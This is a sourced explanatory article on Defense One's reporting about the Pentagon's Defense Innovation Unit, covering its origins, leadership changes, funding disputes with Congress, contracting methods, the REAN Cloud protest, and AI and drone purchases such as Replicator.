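# Defense One's coverage of the Defense Innovation Unit and the Pentagon's outreach to Silicon Valley

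## What is Defense One, and why did the Pentagon open an office in Silicon Valley?

Defense One is an American news site that covers the US military and international security, mainly for people who work in those fields. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) is a small office of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) that looks for commercial technology the armed forces could use and pays companies to build prototypes. Defense Secretary Ash Carter announced the office in April 2015 as Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, or DIUx, and the Pentagon dropped "Experimental" in August 2018. Defense One reported the plan the day before Carter announced it. It has since covered the office's changes of leader, its purchases of artificial intelligence and drones, and the Pentagon's disputes with technology companies.

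DIU, now also called the Department of War Innovation Unit, says it was created because commercial technology was advancing faster than military research and the armed forces bought things too slowly to keep up. It also considers the barriers to selling to the military too high for small firms and first-time sellers. Its account leaves out distrust of the government, which took up much of Defense One's first article on the subject.

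### The site, its owners and its reporters

Atlantic Media, which also published Quartz and National Journal, launched Defense One in July 2013 with a newsroom of three under Kevin Baron. The company wanted readers in the executive branch, Congress, contracting firms and think tanks, according to MediaPost's *Mag Bag* (2013), and the large weapons maker Northrop Grumman helped sponsor the launch. Defense One began as an offshoot of Government Executive, a publication for federal officials, and still belongs to GovExec, which publishes Government Executive. The private-equity firm Growth Catalyst Partners took a controlling interest in GovExec in March 2020, according to MediaPost's *GovExec Acquires Forecast International, Expands Defense Portfolio*.

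Defense One makes its money from advertising, sponsored content and events. An early profile, Digiday's *Atlantic Media takes a page from Quartz with Defense One*, named AT&T, PricewaterhouseCoopers and Northrop Grumman as advertisers. The site then had eight full-time editorial staff, who published three or four original pieces a day alongside articles from sister titles. It claimed more than 600,000 unique visitors a month, though the measurement firm comScore considered its traffic too small to measure. GovExec's *Ten Years of Defense One* (2023) reported well over a million page views a month by March 2023, "largely from key leaders" in the field. GovExec owns the site, and the article ends by inviting sponsors. The events also depend on access to senior officials. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel headlined the first Defense One Summit in November 2013, for which Atlantic Media (2013) listed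 Northrop Grumman, PwC and Booz Allen Hamilton as sponsors.

These sponsors matter because DIUx set out to find suppliers other than established contractors like Northrop Grumman. The early coverage shows little sign of deference. The harshest words in Defense One's first article on Carter's trip are about a buying system that favors such companies.

Patrick Tucker, the science and technology editor, has been the site's leading writer on military innovation. He spent nine years as deputy editor of The Futurist and wrote *The Naked Future* (2014), a book about prediction and personal data. Marcus Weisgerber covered the defense industry for years as global business editor. GovExec's *Defense One Announces Promotions Across Editorial Team* (2023) reports that in October 2023 he also became editorial director and Bradley Peniston, deputy editor since 2015, took over as executive editor. Defense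 One now lists Lauren C. Williams, who led coverage of defense IT in 2023, as business editor, and no longer lists Weisgerber on its staff.

### Old FCW articles in the archive

GovExec's publications share articles, which makes it easy to credit the wrong newsroom. Tucker's articles are simple to attribute to Defense One because Washington Technology and Government Executive, which both run them on their own sites, identify Tucker as Defense One's editor.

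Older articles on Defense One's site are harder to attribute. *DIUx searching for Raj Shah replacement* (2018) is now on the site, but FCW (Federal Computer Week), then owned by a different company, did the reporting and should get the credit. The article appeared when Shah, the head of DIUx, left in February 2018. In it, two Silicon Valley sources "told FCW" that his departure had been coming for a long time, and a Pentagon spokesperson declined to tell FCW how close the search was to ending. The same text is on another sister site, Nextgov, as *Raj Shah exits DIUx* (2018).

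This came about through changes in ownership. 1105 Media acquired FCW and a smaller title, Defense Systems, in 2006. Route Fifty's *PostNewsweek Tech Media to be sold to parent of FCW Media Group* (2006) described the Washington Post Company's sale of Defense Systems. On August 31, 2021, GovExec (2021) announced that it had bought 1105's government-technology group, which gave FCW, Defense Systems, GCN and Washington Technology the same owner as Defense One. GovExec said the transition would take several months but gave no date for moving old articles. In May 2023, Konkel, Mazmanian and Schneider (2023) announced in *Combining FCW and Nextgov* that the two titles, direct competitors until the purchase, would become one publication called Nextgov/FCW.

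Defense One's site now has a section labeled "Defense Systems". Defense One files new stories there, but an older page of the section lists articles from May 2021, three months before GovExec owned the *Defense Systems* title. The label therefore doesn't show which publication produced an article. It is sensible to treat anything in the section from before the end of August 2021 as the work of FCW or another 1105 title unless the text shows otherwise, and to go by the byline after that. Nextgov's archive needs the same care, because the photograph with its *Carter sizes up emerging technology in Silicon Valley visit* (2016) is credited to Sean Lyngaas of FCW.

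### What Carter announced

Carter, a physicist by training, had spent time at Stanford after stepping down as deputy defense secretary in late 2013. He returned as secretary on April 23, 2015, to give a lecture titled "Rewiring the Pentagon". No sitting defense secretary had visited Silicon Valley since William Perry in 1996.

Carter began his case by reminding the audience that military money had helped to produce GPS, Apple's Siri and the self-driving car, according to the Department of Defense's official account, *Carter Seeks Tech-sector Partnerships for Innovation*. The Pentagon still paid for about half of all federal research and development, some $72 billion that year. But companies had taken these inventions much further than the government had, and the Pentagon now wanted to work with them on autonomy, robotics, data science and many other areas. Carter called startups "the leading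 edge of commercial innovation" and said that the Pentagon's own researchers had too few ways to get their inventions into use.

DIUx was one of four measures. The Pentagon would also make a small investment through In-Q-Tel, the nonprofit that backs startups for the intelligence agencies. It would set up a branch of the US Digital Service, the team of technologists that had helped fix healthcare.gov. And it would extend a fellowship that sent about 15 of its people a year to companies such as Oracle and FedEx, adding a second year for them to apply what they had learned.

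The new office's modest job was to scout for technology, get to know people, and act as a local point of contact. Carter said that helping startups find work with the Pentagon would come "down the road". That order makes sense if the main problem was that the two sides had stopped talking, but much less sense if companies already knew how the Pentagon bought things and didn't want to sell to it that way.

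### Distrust, or a bad customer?

Defense One had set out both possibilities a week earlier, in Defense One's *New Pentagon Chief Carter to Court Silicon Valley* (2015).

The first problem was distrust over the surveillance programs that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), disclosed in 2013. These programs included efforts to undermine the security measures that companies like Google and Facebook used to protect customers' data. A senior defense official told Defense One that Carter would talk about "the frustrations that have resulted from things like Snowden". An unnamed Facebook employee, asked about ever working for the Pentagon, said that "the Snowden incident dented my trust". One person's view of a career choice is poor evidence of whether Facebook, or any other company, would sell to the military.

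The article's other evidence was an estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, that the scandal could cost the industry as much as $35 billion over three years as foreign customers went elsewhere. ITIF (2013) had projected a loss of between $22 billion and $35 billion by 2016 for American cloud-computing firms alone, and published it in August 2013, not "last year" as Defense One wrote in 2015. The top figure assumed that these firms would lose a fifth of their potential foreign revenue, according to Forrester's *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects*. In it, the analyst James Staten objected that ITIF had considered only what companies outside the United States would do, and he put the possible damage at up to $180 billion. Forecasts that vary so much with what they include deserve little weight as measurements, and neither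 counts companies that turned the Pentagon away.

Jason Tama, a Brookings Institution fellow whom Defense One quoted at length, gave a financial reason for some technology companies to avoid the Pentagon. He argued that a company that stores large amounts of customer data depends on its customers' trust. Any visible tie to the security agencies puts that trust at risk, and no defense contract is large enough to make up for losing it. Tama said such firms saw the association as Superman sees kryptonite. His argument is better than the Facebook employee's remark because it would hold even for a company whose staff had no objection to the military. But a firm that makes small satellites or warehouse robots, with no store of private data to protect, has far less reason to stay away.

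Tama had a different explanation for those companies, and he thought it was the more important one. The Pentagon was "just a really bad customer" for small, fast-moving firms. Unlike startups, large contractors had the expertise to work through a complicated and opaque purchasing system, and enough money to wait out a long sale that might never close. Tama said this problem had "nothing to do with Snowden or any other ideological red herring".

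*There's no app for that* (Tama, 2015), the full study, came out in July 2015 and drew on interviews with dozens of people in technology and national security. That is more evidence than the distrust explanation had, though interviews cannot show how many firms stayed out for each reason. Tama wrote it as a federal executive fellow, with a disclaimer that the views were not those of the Coast Guard or the government. Brookings summarized the finding as a market controlled by a few merged "traditional" contractors and nearly closed to everyone else. Defense One added that acquiring a weapons program took an average of two years, citing a Government Accountability Office report that it did not name. That figure adds little because weapons programs are a poor guide to how long a startup would wait to sell the Pentagon software.

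The two diagnoses call for different remedies. If distrust is the obstacle, the secretary should visit, explain and reassure. Carter did a good deal of this. On the eve of the speech, officials stressed in Defense One's *Pentagon Sets Up a Silicon Valley Outpost* (2015) how little the Pentagon did in domestic cybersecurity. It would respond only to attacks of very significant consequence, which one official estimated at under 2 percent of those against the country. Defense One called NSA activity the "primary cultural and political issue" between the two sides. CISAC's *Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter unveils cyber strategy, calls for renewed partnership* reported that Stanford researcher Herb Lin thought repairing relations would be "a hard task" but that Carter had as good a chance as anyone.

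If the Pentagon is a bad customer, it has to change how it buys, and speeches will not help much. The remedies that Brookings listed from Tama's study include a more predictable federal budget, a national debate about how much risk of delay, overspending and failure to accept, and reform of the civil service and military personnel rules. An office in California could not bring about any of these. Peter Newell, a Palo Alto consultant who had run the Army's Rapid Equipping Force, told Defense One that the hard work would begin when an idea had to leave the "incubator" and enter the military's own system. He thought the Pentagon already had many of the tools but had to train people to use them and to expect some failures. He also wanted front-line troops to meet the engineers and describe their problems directly.

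### The first months

Defense One's *Pentagon Sends an Engineer and a Navy SEAL to Woo Silicon Valley* (2015) introduced the office's first two leaders in early August, as they were starting work. George Duchak, the director, had worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory, at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and in the private sector. Rear Admiral Brian Hendrickson, the military deputy, had served with SEAL teams and had a Harvard MBA. They worked near Moffett Field, an airfield that Google was leasing. Officials had hoped for a start in May. DIU (2022) dates the formal opening to August 25, at least three weeks after Duchak and Hendrickson started work.

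Besides the two worries from April, the article reported that some companies feared the Pentagon would take their intellectual property. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief buyer, promised to respect it. Robert Work, the deputy secretary, answered the complaint about speed by saying the Pentagon had to prove "that we aren't this big ponderous beast".

The Pentagon had given Duchak few resources. In late October he told DoD News (2015), the Pentagon's own news service, that his instructions were "to be matchmakers". DIUx had no money to fund promising technology. It could introduce a company to a military laboratory or program office and help the company through the rules, but the laboratory or program office had to decide whether it was interested. Duchak had filled one of four posts for outside experts. That hire took seventy days, Breaking Defense reported, and Duchak joked at a conference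 that the office had grown by 50 percent in a month because it had added one person.

Duchak was optimistic about trust. He believed large technology companies had become much more willing to deal with the Pentagon since the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, and Nextgov's *DOD's head of Silicon Valley outreach sees post-Sony opening* (2015) quoted him calling the change a "sea change". Google had been "very receptive", Apple less so. He admitted that this was an impression, and he had good reason to want it to be true. Protests by Google employees in 2018 showed that trust was still an issue.

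In its first eight months, DIUx got three of the 20 projects in its pipeline under contract, Syeed (2016) reported for Bloomberg in *The Pentagon Reboots Its Silicon Valley Outpost*. If distrust had been the main obstacle and the companies were coming round, as he claimed, contracts should have followed fairly quickly. An office with so few people might have struggled anyway, but the result looks much more consistent with Tama's account of the Pentagon as a bad customer than with a boycott. Carter seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since by then he had replaced the office's leaders.

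## Who has run the unit, and how secure have its money and standing been?

DIUx began with no money for projects, and its director did not report directly to the defense secretary. By 2024 the law required that the director do so, and Congress had reportedly given the unit close to $1 billion for a single year. The directors' jobs have been less secure than the unit itself.

| Director | Dates | Reported to | Why he left |
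|---|---|---|---|
| George Duchak | Aug. 2015 – May 2016 | Not directly to the secretary | Carter replaced him |
| Raj Shah | May 2016 – Feb. 2018 | Defense secretary, then the undersecretary for research and engineering | Returned to the private sector |
| Sean Heritage (acting) | From Feb. 2018 | Undersecretary | Filled in during the search for a successor |
| Mike Brown | Sept. 2018 – Sept. 2022 | Undersecretary | Finished four years, frustrated by lack of support |
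| Doug Beck | May 2023 – Aug. 2025 | Defense secretary | Resigned, reportedly under political pressure |
| Emil Michael (acting) | Aug. 2025 – March 2026 | Defense secretary, while also serving as undersecretary | West took over |
| Owen West | March – Oct. 2026 | Defense secretary | "Leave of absence" to run a drone office |
| Travis Metz (acting) | From Oct. 2026 | Defense secretary | |

### Carter starts again

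Carter replaced both of the office's leaders on May 11, 2016, nine months after they started work. According to Defense One's *Pentagon Shakes Up Silicon Valley Outreach*, the new managing partner was Raj Shah, a former F-16 pilot who had founded a cybersecurity company. His partners included Christopher Kirchhoff from the National Security Council and Isaac Taylor, the first head of operations at Google's experimental lab. DIUx would open a second office in Boston and report directly to the secretary's office.

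Officials presented the changes as a natural step toward working more like Silicon Valley, and Carter called them a "sign of confidence". He also said that the first year had exposed the shortcomings of the whole department as much as those of DIUx. That was fair to Duchak, who had worked with almost no staff or money, but it made the remedy questionable, since new partners in California could not fix the department.

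Critics told Defense One that the outreach had taken up far too much of the Pentagon's attention, and they doubted that it could remove the real barriers. Some entrepreneurs who liked the idea complained that sole-source contracts, which are awarded without competition, took too long to get and were far too complex.

The officials largely conceded this. "We are still the federal government," one said, adding that there would always be hurdles but that DIUx was an attempt to make the process friendlier. Carter said he would ask Congress to change the law where that would help. Another official argued that the Pentagon was at least a stable partner that planned for the long term, while startups chased quick revenue, but this does not answer Tama's complaint about slow sales.

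Defense One also quoted criticism of DIUx that it attributed to Congress in the 2017 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy and authorizes spending. The words come from an April 2016 subcommittee draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 4909—FY17 National Defense Authorization Bill* (2016), and the act did not become law until December 2016. The draft called DIUx "a helpful step", which Defense One left out, but raised concerns about the focus on one region, the amount of money for so new an office, and poor coordination with the military's own laboratories. Carter's Boston office addressed only the first of these concerns.

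### The fight over $45 million

For fiscal year 2017, the Pentagon requested $30 million in research money for the program that housed DIUx and another $14.7 million to run the office. The House Armed Services Committee cut the $30 million to zero. FedScoop's *Obama threatens veto of defense bill over tech outpost funding* (2016) reported that on May 16 the White House objected to the "complete elimination" of the investment money and threatened to veto the defense bill. The White House also objected to several other parts of the bill, including its plans for Cyber Command and war funding, so it is unclear whether President Obama would have vetoed it over DIUx alone.

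The House bill would also have limited DIUx to spending 80 percent of its funds until Carter sent Congress a report on the office. Negotiators from the two chambers then changed the percentages, and much of the press misreported the new ones. Section 222 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 114–328* (2016) limited DIUx to spending 75 percent of its operating money and 25 percent of its research money until the report arrived.

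Washington Examiner's *Bill would withhold cash from Carter's innovation hubs* (2016) applied the harsher limit to all of the money and reported that DIUx would get only a quarter of its funding. FedScoop's *Three-quarters of DIUx funding under fire in authorization bill* had the research limit right but put the cut in operating money at 20 percent instead of 25. Nextgov's *DIUx moving forward in Austin as Congress tightens leash* (2016), an FCW article, gave both figures correctly. If DIUx had received its full request, the law would have let it spend about $18.5 million before delivering the report, compared with about $11 million under the Examiner's version.

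DIUx might still not receive the full request. *Congress Passes National Defense Authorization Act* (Thomas, 2016) reported that the final act's funding tables also put the $30 million at zero. Thomas, of the American Institute of Physics (AIP), pointed out that an authorization act does not bind the committees that appropriate money. The zero was therefore a strong message from Congress but not a final cut. The limits in Section 222 were firmer because they covered any money DIUx received for the year.

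In return, Congress required Carter's report to cover the unit's charter, staffing and measures of success, its treatment of companies' intellectual property, and the successes and failures of contracts already awarded. The report also had to explain how DIUx would avoid duplicating the work of DARPA, the military laboratories, In-Q-Tel and the government's research program for small businesses.

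### Did the office duplicate others?

The longest-lasting objection was that DIUx duplicated existing work. In October 2016 Anish Goel, a staff member of the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained that Carter kept praising the innovation in San Francisco when "to get to San Francisco he flew over all the labs". FedScoop also reported Shah's reply that DIUx was "solely focused" on commercial technology, markets and investment. It looked for products that people outside the Pentagon had already invested in heavily, so that the military could get them sooner and for less.

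In 2017, Representative Mac Thornberry, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, was still asking, "What is this office doing that's different from what others are doing?" DIUx officials replied that they reached companies outside the usual defense industry. The exchange appears in Defense One's *Mattis plans to bolster DIUX*, which is in the site's Defense Systems section and so probably came from a different newsroom. The article also reports that critics had faulted DIUx in its first year for giving contracts to companies that had already worked for the Pentagon.

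Shah's answer works for the laboratories, because inventing something and buying what a company already sells are different jobs. It is less convincing for In-Q-Tel, which also looked for technology in startups. It also doesn't address a narrower complaint from the negotiators on the 2017 act, who noted that DIUx's customers included Special Operations Command, which had its own buying authority and innovation office. They wanted DIUx to work with parts of the military that had neither.

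Nextgov reported that DIUx had been working in Austin, Texas, since September 2016, though it had no formal office there. Christy Abizaid, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, led the work and was recruiting reservists and National Guard members who had civilian jobs in technology. She had met with the Texas National Guard and visited Fort Hood to find out what they needed.

The negotiators' most serious worry, as Thomas reported it, was that the Pentagon had not reformed its contracting enough to work with unfamiliar companies. If they were right, startups that DIUx persuaded to try might end up frustrated and want nothing more to do with the military, and better outreach would only increase their number.

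### Support from Mattis, and a lower place in the Pentagon

When Carter left office in January 2017, DIUx could easily have closed, since it was so closely tied to him. But his successor, Jim Mattis, visited the California office that August and backed it. "I don't embrace it; I enthusiastically embrace it," Defense One quoted him as saying. By then the Pentagon had given DIUx special authority to hire people in as little as a day and to sign contracts of up to $5 million without the usual procedures. The article added that Congress had not carried out its threats to cut the budget. That is too generous to Congress, which had limited DIUx's spending eight months earlier.

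DIUx's funding grew under Mattis. FCW's article on Shah's departure, now on Defense One's site, reported expected funding of $54 million for 2018 and a request for $71 million for 2019. It also said that DIUx's leaders would report to the undersecretary for research and engineering instead of the secretary. Congress had created that post in the 2017 act by splitting an older job in two. According to Thomas, the negotiators wanted this undersecretary to take risks and have "the latitude to fail", while a second undersecretary watched costs and schedules. In principle that suited DIUx well, but the unit now had to compete for the attention of an official with many larger programs.

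Shah left in February 2018 to return to the private sector. FCW's reporting did not link his departure to the new arrangement. Navy Captain Sean Heritage, the military deputy, filled in for him.

In August Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan made the unit permanent as DIU in a memo that called it a "proven, valuable asset", according to Axios' *Pentagon makes its Silicon Valley unit permanent*. The unit also had support in Congress. During the House debate on 2019 defense spending, Representative Russell credited it with an app for planning aerial refueling and said that it "pays for itself many times over". But a later deputy secretary could have reversed Shanahan's decision with another memo.

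### Brown and "benign neglect"

Mike Brown, a former chief executive of the cybersecurity company Symantec, took over DIU in September 2018. He was later nominated for undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment, a much more powerful job overseeing the buying system that DIU was trying to get around, but he withdrew in July 2021.

The following spring Brown announced that he would leave DIU at the end of his four years. The account of his reasons comes from Breaking Defense's *Outgoing DIU head 'frustrated… we're not supported' more by big Pentagon* (2022), not from Defense One. Brown described "benign neglect" by senior officials who praised commercial technology in speeches but paid no attention to DIU's budget. Funding had fallen by 20 percent from fiscal 2021 to 2022, and other Pentagon offices had taken some of his staff positions. Brown had not met in person with Deputy Secretary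 Kathleen Hicks for over a year. He said it had been "the same thing" under Trump and singled out Mike Griffin, the undersecretary when he arrived, as "not a big supporter" of DIU financially. Griffin declined to comment.

A Pentagon spokesman replied that Hicks valued DIU's work. He said Brown met regularly with Heidi Shyu, by then the undersecretary, and Shyu met regularly with Hicks, which he called standard practice in any large organization. That is a reasonable defense of how Hicks arranged her meetings, but it also confirms Brown's broader point, because DIU's case reached the top of the Pentagon only through Shyu.

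The budget figures support him. Inside Defense's *Vaunted Defense Innovation Unit nearing inflection point* put DIU's funding at $103 million in fiscal 2021 and $79.3 million in 2022, a drop of 23 percent. The Pentagon asked for $89.4 million for 2023, still below DIU's 2021 funding. In 2016, members of Congress had wanted to give DIUx less than the Pentagon requested, but they complained that the 2023 request was too low.

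Congress then gave DIU more money. AIP reported that the unit's funding rose from $43 million in 2022 to $112 million in 2023, excluding the National Security Innovation Network, which DIU oversaw. AIP's 2022 figure is far below Inside Defense's, probably because the two counted different things, so it is safest to compare each source's figures only with its own. Defense Daily reported that DIU's prototype awards to companies totaled $502.5 million in fiscal 2023, more than four times AIP's figure for the unit's own budget. Most of that money must have come from elsewhere, presumably from the parts of the military that wanted the technology.

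### Beck gets the direct line back

In April 2023 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin chose Doug Beck, an Apple executive and Navy Reserve captain, as the next director and restored DIU's direct reporting line to the secretary. Beck started in May, according to his later testimony to the House Armed Services Committee. The 2023 budget increase came while DIU was still under Shyu, so the unit did not need a direct line to the secretary to get more money, though it may have helped with what followed.

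For fiscal 2024 Congress appropriated $938 million for DIU, about $842 million more than the Pentagon had requested, according to Federal News Network's *DoD advisory board calls on the Pentagon to expand DIU*. That implies a request of roughly $96 million, so Congress provided almost ten times as much. The $938 million figure comes from a news outlet, not the appropriations act. Albon (2025) recalled in *Defense Innovation Unit head Doug Beck resigns* that Congress was proposing nearly $1 billion around the time Beck took over, which is consistent with the figure but doesn't confirm the final amount. For 2025 the House Appropriations Committee called for more than $1.3 billion, though that sum also covered other efforts to buy from small and unfamiliar companies.

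Congress also wrote DIU into law in the NDAA for fiscal 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Innovation Ecosystem*. Under the statute, as summarized in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, the director reports directly to the secretary and can raise the unit's business with him without any other official's permission. Brown had lacked that access. A future secretary who wanted to move DIU back under an undersecretary would now need Congress to change the law. The secretary still picks the director, however, so the statute protects the office much more than the person running it.

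Doug Beck left as DIU's chief in August 2025. Defense One's *DIU leader exits, leaving behind a blueprint for faster tech* (2025) attributed his departure to political pressure, citing sources in the department. It noted a Reuters report that Pentagon officials had raised concerns about Beck's donations to Democrats. Officials also told Defense One that many people had expected the new administration to ask for his resignation because he was a Biden-era appointee, and one said Beck had hoped to stay. Breaking Defense's *Doug Beck out as DIU chief* (2025) similarly described rumors of his exit going back to the start of the administration. Albon found the circumstances unclear, and DIU declined to comment. Political pressure is the most likely explanation, but the evidence for it comes from anonymous sources.

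The outlets also disagree on the day Beck resigned. Defense One wrote that he submitted his resignation on Friday, which would be August 22, while Defense News put it on Monday, August 25. Both could be right if he resigned before the weekend and the news came out after it.

Poor results seem an unlikely reason for Beck's departure. Much of the praise in Defense One's article came from former officials, one of whom credited him with making the Pentagon's buying reforms possible, but former colleagues tend to be kind. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's actions are better evidence. In March 2025 his office issued a memo that essentially told the rest of the military to buy as DIU did, and it gave DIU's director a part in planning the change. The policy was still in place when Beck left five months later.

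### Michael, West and Metz

Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, became acting director. DIU had reported to the undersecretary's office from 2018 to 2023, and it now had no separate director who could disagree with the undersecretary. Michael insisted that this was temporary. He told reporters that DIU was "a separate organization independently created in law", according to Defense News' *Pentagon CTO says Defense Innovation Unit will remain independent* (2025). It would continue to report directly to the secretary, according to Maher (2025), in *Pentagon tech chief says DIU will continue to report to SECDEF*.

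The arrangement lasted about seven months. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (2026) announced that Owen West, a former assistant secretary for special operations, would be its next director. Hegseth had also made DIU a "field activity", a standing organization that serves the whole department. His memo placed DIU and five other bodies, including DARPA, in an "innovation ecosystem" led by Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. ExecutiveGov (2026) reported that West took over in March.

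This left DIU with a direct line to the secretary and an undersecretary setting its direction. West (2026) presented the two as compatible in his May testimony to Congress, *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*. He called DIU a "principal staff assistant" by law, the Pentagon's term for an office that advises the secretary directly, and also described it as aligned with the chief technology officer's strategy. The arrangement works as long as the director and the undersecretary agree. If they disagree about money or priorities, the director has the legal right to go to the secretary, who may still side with the undersecretary.

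West also told Congress about $1.1 billion that the government would spend over 18 months to buy drones through the Drone Dominance Program. Counting that money as DIU's own budget would greatly overstate the unit's size.

In July, West told DefenseScoop that "this could be my last job" (*DIU Owen West aims to reduce the military's cost per kill*, 2026). Eleven weeks later, he took a "leave of absence" to run the Pentagon's office for unmanned systems and help set up a new command for autonomous warfare that Hegseth had just announced, according to Vincent (2026), in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'*. His deputy, Travis Metz, became DIU's second acting director in fourteen months. Metz had spent 25 years in venture capital and private equity before joining the Pentagon in 2025 to work mainly on the drone program, and he had been at DIU only since March, according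 to Defense Innovation Unit's *Travis Metz*. An unnamed official told Vincent that DIU was still "in the same place" in the organization and that Metz would report directly to Hegseth.

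## How does the unit buy commercial AI and autonomous systems, and what has come of it?

For most of its history, DIU has bought things mainly with other offices' money. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reports in *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) that military customers provided more than 90 percent of the money for the 450 prototype awards DIU made from fiscal 2016 to 2023. A purchase therefore starts with a part of the armed forces that has a problem and will usually pay to have it solved.

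### From a problem to a contract

DIU's staff first define the problem with the customer and check that companies already sell something that might solve it. They then publish a short description of the problem, without detailed specifications, through a commercial solutions opening (CSO), a process DIUx introduced in 2016. Companies have about ten days to reply, typically in no more than five pages or 15 slides. DIU and the customer invite the most promising companies to pitch, ask one or more of those for a full proposal, and negotiate.

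The winners get an "other transaction" (OT) agreement, which lets the Pentagon pay for prototypes outside most ordinary procurement rules. DIU aims to sign within 60 to 90 days of receiving a company's proposal. The trial then lasts one to two years. Software usually takes about 12 months and hardware often 24, according to Canadian Commercial Corporation's *How to work with U.S. DoD's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU)*. If the prototype works, the customer can give the company a follow-on production contract without a new competition.

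The law firm Spencer Fane explains that a company competing for an OT doesn't have to supply certified cost and pricing data or run an accounting system that meets government standards. Large contractors already have such systems, but a startup would have to build one before it had sold anything. Intellectual property was one of the worries Defense One reported in 2015. OTs typically protect it, though the government gets rights over data that passes through the product. The company still pays to prepare its full proposal. The main attraction is the production contract, which a startup that has spent a year proving its product can get without competing again against bigger firms.

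This answers much of Tama's complaint that the Pentagon was a bad customer, but DIU is slower than it advertises. In 2017 an article in Defense One's Defense Systems section credited DIUx with a process that could fund projects in less than 60 days. GAO found that 85 percent of awards through 2023 missed the 90-day goal, with an average of about 172 days. DIU officials kept the goal but called it an ideal rather than something they could achieve soon. DIU still tells companies in *Open Solicitations* that it is "often awarding within 60-90 days". Six months is much better than years, but a small company that budgets for three months could run short of cash.

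The unit has also reached fewer newcomers than its best-known figure suggests. Beck told Congress in May 2025 that over 91 percent of DIU's vendors were nontraditional contractors. Only 32 percent of the vendors were new to the Pentagon. The law defines nontraditional contractors as companies that have not recently held a Pentagon contract subject to the full government accounting standards, so a company can sell to the Pentagon for years in other ways and still qualify.

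### REAN Cloud

One early purchase moved through these steps so quickly that it ended in a legal dispute. In January 2017, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and equipment around the world, started looking for a way to run its old software in a commercial cloud after some of its servers were damaged. No other Pentagon office had a solution, so the command went to DIUx. DIUx agreed to help if the command paid and the competition also covered problems at other Pentagon offices.

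DIUx posted a combined notice on March 10, and 21 companies replied. It invited five to present, and two of them received requests for full proposals. On May 23, 74 days after the notice, the Army signed a prototype agreement on the command's behalf with REAN Cloud, a reseller of Amazon's cloud services. The chronology comes from GAO's *Oracle America, Inc* (2018), a later ruling against the deal.

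The agreement began at $2.4 million for moving up to six applications. In August the Army added $6.6 million to move whole "enclaves" of software, bringing the total to $9 million. The FCW article in Defense One's archive described a "$6.6 million" pilot, which matches the August increase rather than the total.

On February 1, 2018, the Army gave REAN a follow-on agreement with a ceiling of $950 million, more than a hundred times the value of the pilot. Other parts of the Pentagon could order through it. The government's own cost estimate, finished seven weeks earlier, was $117 million. The first order came to $14 million.

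Oracle, a competitor that had not answered the original notice, protested on February 20. Two days later Pentagon leaders told DIUx to have new orders paused, and in March they cut the deal's ceiling to $65 million and restricted it to Transportation Command. GAO still upheld Oracle's protest on May 31.

GAO accepted that the pilot was a prototype, which Oracle had disputed, but found that the Army had not met two conditions for skipping a new competition. First, the prototype agreement had to provide for follow-on production, but REAN's did not. The Army pointed to a general DIUx notice from 2016 that included the phrase "possible follow-on production", but GAO ruled that the provision had to be in the agreement itself. Second, REAN had to have finished the prototype, but the enclave work was still under way. GAO recommended that the Army end the agreement and pay Oracle's legal costs.

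Nextgov's *GAO Rules Against Pentagon's Experimental $950 Million Cloud Deal* (2018) described a ruling issued under a protective order. It reported the second fault correctly. It gave the first as the Pentagon's failure to choose the companies competitively, but that is not a ground for the decision in the public version.

The Army could have avoided both faults by writing a sentence about production into the agreement and waiting for REAN to finish, and both were easy to avoid in later deals. The broad notice is a harder problem. It included mapping services and data analysis that Transportation Command did not want, and it allowed servers on military premises when the command wanted only a commercial cloud. GAO let Oracle protest partly because of these differences. Short, open descriptions let companies propose ideas that a military office would never have thought to specify. But it is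 hard for a company to decide whether to compete when the notice describes neither the work nor its scale and the eventual contract may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

### AI prototypes

DIU's AI purchases have mostly been small by Pentagon standards. Harmonious Rook, one of six projects GAO examined closely, used commercial data and machine learning to spot deliberate interference with satellite navigation. It had cost $8.3 million by the end of fiscal 2023, across four prototypes for customers with different needs. Officials said that by November 2024 three of the four were supplying data to several organizations. The project's military partner told GAO it would have struggled to choose a company without DIU's help because the AI industry was changing so fast. That is good evidence that DIU is useful as a guide to the market, though GAO picked the six projects partly for their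 size and they don't represent the rest.

Thunderforge, a more ambitious project, uses generative AI to help military headquarters analyze information and write operational plans. Beck told Congress in 2025 that DIU had awarded a prototype contract and would demonstrate the system in exercises with the US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. He predicted that it would speed up planning.

DIU has also bought software that lets drones from different makers work together. Beck said this effort went from concept to award in five months. In 2025, DIU and its partners offered a $100 million prize, which West called the Pentagon's largest ever, for ways to task and coordinate autonomous systems. A prize that large so soon after the first awards suggests the Pentagon did not consider the problem solved.

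### Replicator

This software was meant to coordinate drones from Replicator, a program the Pentagon announced in August 2023. The Pentagon promised to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within two years. DIU chaired the group that carried out the program and used a CSO to find makers of small drone boats.

Three months before the deadline, Beck told Congress that the thousands of systems would arrive that summer. He also said that nearly 100 contractors and major subcontractors were taking part and that about three-quarters of the companies supplying the systems were nontraditional.

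The Washington Times (2025) reported in November that the program seemed to have fielded only hundreds of drones, though the Pentagon keeps the exact number secret. Current and former officials told the paper that turf wars had slowed the work at times, and some established defense companies thought DIU favored Silicon Valley startups.

Replicator also had technical problems. The local station WJBC, summarizing Wall Street Journal reporting, described exercises in which software often failed to identify targets or coordinate groups of vehicles. A rudder fault left one unmanned boat out of control. Switchblade 600 attack drones, which Replicator bought widely, had trouble with electronic jamming and cost about $100,000 each. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, told the Journal that "very, very good things" had come of Replicator but agreed it could have been clearer about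 what it was doing. He sells drones to the Pentagon, so he has an interest in the program's reputation.

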